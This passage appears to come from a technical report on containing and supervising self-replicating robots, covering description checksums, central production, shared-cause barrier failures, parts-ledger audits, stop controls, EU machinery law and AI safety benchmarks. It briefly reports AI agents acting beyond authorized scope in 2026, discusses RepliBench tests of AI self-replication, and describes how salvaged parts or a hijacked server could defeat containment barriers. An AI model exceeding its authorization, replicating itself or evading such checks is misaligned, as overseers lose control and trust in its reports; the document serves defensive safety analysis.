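These odds are less reassuring when almost every copy is bad. At one error in a million bits, only about one copy in 22,000 is perfect, and about a quarter of the copies that pass a 16-bit checksum are corrupted. A 32-bit checksum reduces that to about 1 in 200,000, but the machine still has to make about 22,000 attempts for each copy it accepts. At one error in a billion bits, 99% of copies are perfect, and a 32-bit checksum would let through about 2 corrupted copies in a trillion. The real figure should be even lower, because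 most bad copies would have a single wrong bit, and common types of checksum catch all single-bit errors.

Correcting errors before checking for them is therefore better. The simplest way is to store the description three times and take a majority vote on each bit. At one error per million bits, this reduces the share of bad copies from nearly all to about 1 in 33,000, but the machine must store 30 million bits. Ellery and Eiben regard repetition as inefficient and describe codes that add a few extra bits calculated from the data. One of the simplest, a Hamming code, adds three bits to every four and can correct one error in each group of seven. It leaves about 1 bad copy in 19,000 and needs only 17.5 million bits.

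On modern chips, either method takes up almost no extra space. But Ellery's lunar machine would store its data in wires woven through magnetic rings, at 2.5 million bits per cubic metre. The description would fill 4 cubic metres unprotected, 7 with the Hamming code and 12 with three copies.

A longer checksum will not fix every weakness in the check. If each parent calculates a new checksum from its own description, an error that gets through once will have a valid checksum in every later generation, so the reference value must come from the original. Someone could also change the description and recalculate the checksum, so the description needs a digital signature as well. Even with a correct description, the parent may build the machine badly. A rising number of corrected errors is an early sign that the copying equipment is wearing out.

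Ellery and Eiben also mention making the description so brittle that any error produces a machine that doesn't work. Encryption might achieve part of this, because with a suitable method one wrong bit can garble a whole section of the description. The drawback of a brittle description is that more copies fail.

### Confining production to one site

Eiben and colleagues favour central production more than the lunar paper does. They discuss robots that evolve, with good performers contributing their designs to the next generation. In their proposal, robots cannot reproduce "in the wild". A reproduction centre builds every offspring with 3D printers, robot arms and a store of ready-made components. Staff can limit the number built each day, examine a new design before it is built, test each new robot before its release, and shut down reproduction altogether. The designs can mix freely in software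 because a design is harmless until the centre builds it.

They also suggest that detailed simulations could warn of where evolution is heading, although they think accurate prediction is not yet possible. Their other suggestion is to build in values, such as having no wish to reproduce independently. Evolution may remove those values, so the centre would have to check every new robot for them.

Eiben and colleagues think robots are very unlikely to find a way to reproduce outside the centre, and they worry more that robots might stop sharing their data. They also describe a failure that the robots need not intend. If people give extra energy to robots with big eyes, or hesitate to shut them down, those robots will leave more offspring.

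In *Evolution of Things*, Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011) compare secure sites for evolving machines with those for research on dangerous germs, but note that confinement does not work for a robot companion or a waste-eating organism, which has to live among people. For those cases they call for a "kill switch" that shuts the system down and a "freeze switch" that stops evolution but leaves the machines working.

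There is also a case for fixed production when nothing evolves. In 2004 Chris Phoenix and K. Eric Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing should use factories instead of small machines that replicate freely. A factory could make the parts for another factory, so capacity could still grow exponentially, but the factory would not need to move about, live off natural resources or mutate. Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* adds the economic argument that tiny self-replicating machines would be "needlessly inefficient and complicated", whereas people have always used tools to make better tools.

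The argument applies even better to large robots, because ordinary factories already exist. A plant that makes ten robots a day produces 3,600 in 360 days. One self-replicating robot, doubling every 30 days without limit, becomes 4,096 in the same time. Until near the end of the year, the factory has produced more robots and is easier to control. Ellery and Eiben's objection is stronger on the Moon, where the first factory would have to arrive by rocket.

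A fixed site does not contain a factory if the factory's products can build elsewhere, so the assessor should examine what leaves the site as well as what happens inside. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* calls self-replication a poor criterion for judging whether a system could run away or be hijacked. A factory that cannot copy itself could still make thousands of dangerous robots for whoever controls it. Signs that containment has failed include missing stock, unexplained running hours and a robot in the field that the factory has no record of making.

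### Barriers that fail together

If four barriers each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail in the same year is 1 in 100 million. Now suppose a single event, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, would defeat all four. With *k* barriers that each fail with probability *p*, and a shared cause with probability *c*, the chance of total failure is

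*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

In this case *P* is about 1 in 1,000, or 100,000 times the first estimate. Adding a fifth barrier with the same weakness would hardly change *P*.

For example, three shared causes could lead to this. The table applies only if the robots can program and connect whatever they salvage, which no robot has yet demonstrated.

| Barrier | Robots salvage processors | Robots salvage motors, batteries and solar panels | An intruder controls the owner's server |
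|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld part | May fail | Fails | Holds |
| Withheld energy | Holds | Fails | May fail |
| Broadcast instructions | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Permission for each copy | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Fixed controller | Fails | Holds | May fail |
| Check on the description | Fails | Holds | May fail |
| Single production site | May fail | May fail | May fail |

"May fail" means the result depends on the design, for example whether the same server also unlocks the charging docks and holds the reference checksum.

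Four barriers fail in the first column because they rely on the original controller to enforce them. A robot that builds its copy around a salvaged processor would bypass all four. The ability to use scrap could therefore weaken every barrier in the table, even those unrelated to the supply of parts.

The lunar controls also share causes of failure. The two cut-offs involve different materials from different places, but a large stockpile would defeat both. Ellery's virus is meant to act when the copy counter fails, but he would store both in the same kind of magnetic memory, so whatever damages one may damage the other.

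An assessor can find shared dependencies by listing the hardware, software, power source, location and people that each barrier relies on. Two barriers that share an item count as one barrier against the failure of that item. The assessor can test this by disabling one item, such as a server, and checking which barriers still work.

### Whether containment is premature

These containment measures may seem excessive for robots that need a person to steer them and a supply of ready-made modules. *Evolution of Things* described self-replication of basic elements such as motors and microelectronics as unsolved even in principle, and demonstrations since then have not changed that. *The Next Evolution* argues that large machines that reproduce and evolve are the least likely kind of self-replicator to appear soon and are unlikely to be a danger in the near term. It rates self-replicating software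 as the more pressing risk. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026), by a metallurgist with a background in industrial process engineering, is also sceptical.

Eiben and colleagues reply that people who wait for the problems to arise will probably act too late. In 2021 they expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve at least partly by themselves to appear within a decade. They add that such robots could do harm without human-level intelligence if they were numerous and cooperated, as ants and wasps do. *The Next Evolution* also supports planning ahead, and suggests testing measures against unwanted evolution on software replicators before those measures are needed for hardware.

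Both sides have a point, because some barriers cost much more than others. The Columbia robots don't need a server that approves every copy, since they stop when the operator closes the control program. But giving each module a serial number, locking up the spares and limiting what the controller can store all cost little, and these measures are much harder to add once thousands of modules are in use.

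The owner can add the expensive barriers as the robot gains abilities. If a copy makes another copy without an operator, the owner should require permission for each new robot and check every description against the original. If a robot gets a salvaged motor or processor working without help, withholding parts no longer reliably contains it, and the owner should keep it on a site with no scrap within reach.

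## Supervising physical action and stopping the machine

Containment barriers can fail without warning, so somebody has to watch the robots and be able to stop them. A robot's physical action is unmonitored unless someone who can intervene in time is observing it. If a camera records a robot cutting into a live cable but nobody watches the recording until the next morning, the action is unmonitored.

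A supervisor can intervene in time only if four delays add up to less than the time until harm:

*t*<sub>see</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>send</sub> + *t*<sub>stop</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>.

Suppose a robot is two metres from a person and rolling towards them at half a metre per second, so it will reach them in 4 seconds. The video takes 0.5 seconds to reach the supervisor, who needs 2 seconds to react. The stop command takes another 0.2 seconds and the brakes 0.5, so the robot stops after 3.2 seconds, with 0.8 to spare. But if the supervisor watches six robots in turn for ten seconds each, every robot goes unwatched for 50 seconds at a time, even though its video is always on the screen.

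The robot's own sensors must therefore handle hazards that develop in seconds. People can concentrate on slower ones, such as an unapproved copy that takes days to build. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), also tells designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

### What a supervisor can measure

| Measurement | What it can reveal | Where it falls short |
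|---|---|---|
| Position | A robot that leaves the site or lingers where it has no work | Satellite positioning works badly indoors, and a location does not show what the robot is doing |
| Energy use | Extra work, such as printing parts | Cold weather, soft ground and worn batteries also raise consumption |
| Parts ledger | Parts missing in the proportions of a robot | It depends on a complete record of salvage |
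| Tool in use | A blade in place of a gripper | A tool made on site may have no entry in the tool list |
| Number of machines | More machines than approvals | Somebody has to find the machines to count them |

Energy readings are most useful when taken for each robot separately. Suppose each of 100 robots uses about 1 kilowatt-hour a day, with a typical random variation of 0.2 kilowatt-hours. Over 30 days, one robot uses 30 kilowatt-hours, give or take about 1. Printing the plastic parts for one copy of the hypothetical 20-kilogram robot takes 38 kilowatt-hours, which would more than double that total. The whole fleet uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours, give or take 11, so the extra 38 might still stand out. But a cold month that raised consumption by 5% would add 150 kilowatt-hours and hide the increase from printing.

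### Finding a copy in the parts ledger

A mass balance compares the parts that should be in the store with those that are there. For each kind of part, the number unaccounted for is

*U* = opening stock + parts received − parts used − parts scrapped − closing stock.

Nuclear inspectors use the same method for uranium and plutonium. The next table applies it to a site that builds ten approved robots in a month. Each robot needs 8 motors, a battery, 10 sensors and a processor board, as in the earlier closure account. For simplicity, the repairs column includes scrapped parts.

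| Part | Opening stock | Received | Approved builds | Repairs | Expected | Counted | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | 60 | 100 | 80 | 22 | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| Batteries | 12 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Sensors | 80 | 120 | 100 | 15 | 85 | 75 | 10 |
| Processor boards | 9 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The missing parts make up exactly one robot, so the supervisor should start looking for an eleventh machine. If the eight motors alone were missing, the likely explanations would be theft, breakage or a clerical error. In a real case, the missing parts would probably not match one robot so exactly, because a copy might have a spare motor or fewer sensors than the original.

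The critical imports are the best parts to count because there are few of them and the owner can give each one a serial number. Weighing plastic could miss a whole copy of the robot, even though plastic makes up 90% of its mass. A site that handles 2,000 kilograms of plastic a month and weighs it to within 1% could be off by 20 kilograms, which is more than the 18 kilograms in a copy.

The supervisor should also keep a running total of discrepancies in the parts count from month to month, because real losses add up while counting errors tend to cancel out. One missing motor looks like a mistake, but if one goes missing every month, enough will be missing after eight months to build a robot.

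Salvage weakens the method because staff may never enter a motor taken from scrap in the ledger. A copy built entirely from unrecorded salvage would leave every balance at zero. Weighing the robots at the gate is one remedy. If a robot leaves at 20 kilograms and returns at 23, it has brought something back, and staff can record the added material before it reaches the workshop.

Counting the robots provides a second check that does not depend on the ledger. If an inspector examines 100 robots at random and finds all of them in the register, then by the earlier formula for zero failures, up to 3% could still be unregistered, or 30 robots in a population of 1,000. This estimate assumes that the inspector is as likely to come across an unregistered robot as a registered one, which may be too optimistic.

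### What a delay costs

If unrecorded robots double in number every 30 days, an inspector who returns after 90 days will find 2<sup>90/30</sup> = 8 times as many. The same calculation helps to set the inspection interval for a machine that could multiply this fast.

The inspection interval should depend on how quickly the owner can remove machines. Suppose there are 10 unrecorded robots, their number doubles every month, and a team can find and remove 50 at the end of each month. The team can reduce the number only if there are fewer than 50 when it starts. Growing from 10 to 50 takes about 70 days, so the inspection interval and the time needed to assemble the team must add up to less than that. If an inspector comes after 90 days, there are already 80 robots, and a month later there are 110 even after the team has removed 50.

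Inspections can also miss things. Let *q* be the chance that an inspection misses every unrecorded robot, and *g* the factor by which their number grows between inspections. Starting from one robot, the average number at discovery is

(1 − *q*)*g* / (1 − *qg*),

provided that *qg* is below 1. With a 20% chance of a miss, monthly inspections find 2.7 robots on average. With inspections every 90 days, *qg* is 1.6 and the average has no upper limit, because the rare cases in which several inspections fail in a row involve such large numbers. In practice, supplies would run out, and a bigger group would be easier to spot. Even so, frequent inspections can be worth more than thorough ones.

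### Three ways to stop a robot

| Function | What triggers it | What the robot does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | Halts as fast as it safely can | It drops a load, falls over or traps someone |
| Loss-of-signal stop | Messages from the controller stop arriving | Halts, sometimes after a short safe movement | It halts in a bad place, or halts needlessly |
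| Return to base | A recall order, low charge or a long loss of signal | Travels to a known place | It moves while nobody can intervene |

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Releasing the button must not restart the machine. The Regulation also treats the emergency stop as a backup to other protective measures, so a developer's safety case can't rely on it alone.

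Stopping a robot is riskier when it is holding something. Suppose an arm is carrying a 10-kilogram battery pack 1.5 metres above the floor. If the power goes off and nothing holds the arm up, the pack will hit the floor at more than 5 metres per second and may catch fire. Lowering it at 25 centimetres per second would avoid the drop, but the arm would keep moving for another 6 seconds. The usual compromise is to fit spring-loaded brakes that engage when the power fails and a gripper that stays shut. But if the arm has pinned someone against a bench, holding it there is also dangerous, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes by hand.

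The Machinery Regulation requires that a power failure or lost connection not cause a held piece to fall. Some robots cannot stay upright without power. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an American trade body, told ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that a statically stable robot stays up when switched off, whereas a dynamically stable one needs constant control to keep its balance. For a walking humanoid, a safe stop may therefore mean kneeling or sitting before the power goes off.

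A robot that builds robots may be holding up an unfinished copy when it is told to stop. When the Columbia tetrahedron lifted part of another robot through a slot, an immediate loss of power could have dropped the structure. The builder should put the copy into a stable position before shutting down, unless a person is in danger.

The stop control also has to work on any copy the robot builds. For machines designed to work together, the Regulation requires stop controls that can halt all related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. A designer can make this easier by allowing a robot to move only while it receives a valid signal. A new, unregistered copy then stays still, even if the supervisor does not know it exists.

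Such a design depends on how long the robot waits before it treats the signal as lost. Suppose the controller sends ten messages a second and 1% fail to arrive, at random:

| Missed messages in a row before stopping | Delay | Average time between needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 0.3 seconds | 28 hours |
| 5 | 0.5 seconds | 32 years |

At one metre per second, waiting for five messages instead of three adds 20 centimetres of travel. Real radio losses come in bursts, such as when a robot passes behind a steel wall, so needless stops will be more common than the table indicates. Staff who have to restart a robot several times a day may stop checking why it halted.

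Returning to base makes sense where a stationary robot would block an exit or could not be recovered. The robot needs a reserve of charge for the journey. One that draws 40 watts and travels at half a metre per second uses 22 watt-hours to cover a kilometre, or 14% of a 160 watt-hour battery. To allow for detours, it should keep perhaps 30% in reserve. If it has lost its signal, the journey is unmonitored, so it should put down its load, switch off its tools and travel slowly. On a site with people about, stopping where it is will often be safer.

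### Copying software onto existing robots

Software can spread to more robots without new hardware, since the bodies, motors and batteries already exist. It needs only compatible machines and permission, or some other means, to install itself. Ordinary software updates already spread this way, although people decide when to send them.

This lets software spread much faster than hardware. Sending a 10-gigabyte program over a 100-megabit connection takes about 13 minutes. If every robot that had the program passed it to one more in that time, 10,000 compatible robots would have it after 14 rounds, or a little over three hours. Building 10,000 robots at a 30-day doubling time would take more than a year. The program's spread would not show up in the parts ledger or the number of machines, so the supervisor has to check which software each robot is running. The Machinery Regulation helps by requiring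 a machine to identify the software it needs for safe operation and to collect evidence of any change to that software.

Most of the evidence on self-copying software concerns AI models on ordinary computers. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* defines autonomous replication as an AI system's ability to create copies of itself that can replicate across the internet. Its tests split this into obtaining resources, obtaining the model's own files, copying them onto another computer and staying there. The original study tested five leading models and found no credible threat at that time, although the models succeeded at many of the components.

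According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. The institute warns that the evaluations simplify the real tasks and that the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without being detected. If each of four steps independently succeeded 60% of the time, all four would succeed only 13% of the time. The models were also weaker at the later steps.

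The institute found no evidence that models tried to replicate spontaneously. Its findings cover models released up to October 2025, so they are a poor guide to the abilities or behaviour of newer ones.

In 2026, some AI agents acted outside the scope that their developers had authorized. Like the institute's tests, these cases are evidence about software only, not about whether an agent can undo a rusty screw or tell a good motor from a bad one. They still matter to an owner who lets an AI agent command robots, because the owner cannot rely on the agent's report alone to know what it did. The energy meters, parts ledger and stop controls should be on systems that the agent cannot change.

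### Safety tests for AI models that direct robots

An AI model that gives commands to a robot also has to recognise physical danger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced a set of tests called ASIMOV, with questions about pictures and about scenarios drawn from real injury reports. The company found that its models scored well, that an adversarial prompt lowered their scores, and that further training reduced the drop. However, the company was testing its own models, and answering a question about a hazard is easier than avoiding one with a moving arm.

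A second version, ASIMOV-2.0, appeared in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). One part tests whether a model can judge the risk and severity of an injury, and another uses video to test whether it recognises danger as events unfold. A third tests whether the model's choices stay within a limit it is given for its own body, such as a payload of 10 kilograms per arm.

The payload test is especially relevant to robots that alter themselves. If a robot replaces a shoulder motor with a salvaged one half as strong, its true limit may fall to 5 kilograms while its instructions still give 10. A model could pass the test perfectly and then drop a 7-kilogram load. The owner therefore has to update the instructions after every change to the body.

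*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) interprets the ASIMOV-2.0 results as evidence that making models larger is not enough for them to understand physical safety, and that they need training on physical situations. If this is right, an assessor should not assume that a newer model will control a robot more safely just because it scores better on mathematics or programming.

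Later work covers more of the path from instruction to movement. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) measures how often language models break safety rules when they direct robots, including rules against harmful contact with people, animals and other robots. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests whether models understand a risk and how they respond to it. Both matter because a model may recognize that a pan is hot and still tell the robot to hand it to a child.

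The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) warns that simulated safety scores, like simulated skills, do not necessarily transfer to real robots. It adds that resetting a test does not show that a robot can recover physically. A simulator can restore a broken glass before the next run, but a real robot has to deal with the pieces on the floor.

Even a model with a high score can take many unsafe actions. One that chooses safely 99% of the time and makes 500 decisions a day will make about five unsafe ones daily. The test scenarios centre on people, objects and everyday tasks, so for a robot that builds robots, an assessor would have to add questions such as whether it asks before taking a motor from a machine that may belong to someone, or whether it stops work when its tool no longer matches its approved list.

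### Standards and laws

| Rule | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, for industrial robots | Revised version published | February 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1, for self-balancing industrial robots | Committee draft in 2026 | Publication planned for about May 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Replaces a 2006 directive | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, sensitive uses such as recruitment | High-risk duties postponed | 2 December 2027 |
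| EU AI Act, AI in certain regulated products | High-risk duties postponed | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | Commission must adopt them | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* says the 2025 version is the first major revision since 2011 and makes functional safety requirements explicit. These requirements cover the parts of a machine that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as the circuit behind an emergency stop. The revision also brings in requirements for robots that work beside people (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025), and WSPS's *New ISO 10218:2025* lists cybersecurity threat assessments among its topics.

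Part 1 of the standard (ISO, 2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine, since an arm without a tool or a task cannot yet do a job. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the complete application, from design and integration to disposal. A robot that fits itself with a new tool is doing some of the work that the standard assigns to a human integrator. Part 1 excludes space robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it would not cover a salvaging robot on the Moon or in a public street.

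Humanoids need a separate standard. ISO notes in its proposal for ISO 25785-1 that its existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not address industrial robots that have to balance actively. The draft covers legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. The Columbia budding robots would fall outside it both for that reason and because they do not balance.

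Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI* describes a six-part national system, with one part covering safety and ethics. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) describes a later proposal that is more relevant to parts accounting. It would require every humanoid to have a unique, tamper-proof identifier and would define the responsibilities of everyone from developers to recyclers. An identifier that stays with a robot until it is scrapped would help inspectors tell approved machines from unrecorded ones, provided that every copy had to have its own identifier before leaving the workshop.

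ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but the EU Machinery Regulation is binding. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it repeals the older Machinery Directive, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Some of its requirements suit self-altering robots well. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. They must also be able to record data about safety-related decisions made by software, and those records must be kept for a year. However, the wording lets the manufacturer define the task, and a task such as "build a copy when needed" would be very broad.

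In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the list of product laws in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. As a result, most of the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), this makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

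The 2026 law also narrows the meaning of "safety function". An AI system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a system meant purely for automation does not qualify. Software that halts an arm near a person would clearly count, but software that decides which parts to collect or when to start building a copy might not, even though its decisions could create most of the risk. The Commission's requirements may settle this, but they don't have to apply until August 2028.

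### Who is the manufacturer when a robot builds a robot

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer must be a human being or a legal entity such as a company, so a robot cannot be one. The definition includes anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use. If a company's robot builds a copy that the company then uses, the company would most likely count as the copy's manufacturer. It would have to assess the copy's risks and declare that the copy meets the regulation's requirements. Doing this for ten copies is manageable if they are identical, but much harder if each contains different salvaged parts.

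The firm that supplied the modules also has duties. The Regulation covers partly completed machinery, which cannot perform a specific application by itself and is meant to become part of a machine. Such products need assembly instructions and a declaration covering the requirements they meet. Some modules may belong in this category, but a Truss Link's status is debatable because it can crawl by itself.

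When a robot alters an existing machine, the change must meet three conditions to count as a "substantial modification". The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it. It must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

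| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The robot replaces a worn motor with an identical one | Not substantial, because the risk stays the same |
| The robot takes on a shape that its maker planned and assessed | Not substantial, so the original manufacturer remains responsible |
| The robot fits a salvaged blade and needs a guard linked to its safety controls | Probably substantial |
| The robot adds a heavy salvaged arm and needs a wider base to stay upright | Probably substantial |

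The person who carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the altered machine, but in the last two cases no person carried it out. The owner who set the robot to work is the obvious person to hold responsible, but the owner could reply that the manufacturer sold a machine capable of altering itself and should have foreseen the result. A manufacturer could try to prevent that argument by listing the approved changes in the manual and excluding all others. The exclusion will be more convincing if the robot's software also enforces it.

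Owners and manufacturers can avoid much of this dispute by agreeing in advance who will be responsible for each copy and each type of alteration, and by recording the responsible party's name beside the machine's serial number in the parts ledger. The Regulation already requires businesses to record who supplied their machinery and to whom they supplied it, and to keep those records for at least ten years.

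The Regulation exempts non-professional users who substantially modify a machine for their own use from the manufacturer's obligations. It also excludes machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, an exclusion that may cover many of the robots described earlier. Both exemptions apply regardless of what the machine can do, so a laboratory robot that learned to copy itself from scrap could remain outside the Regulation until somebody sold it or put it to work elsewhere.
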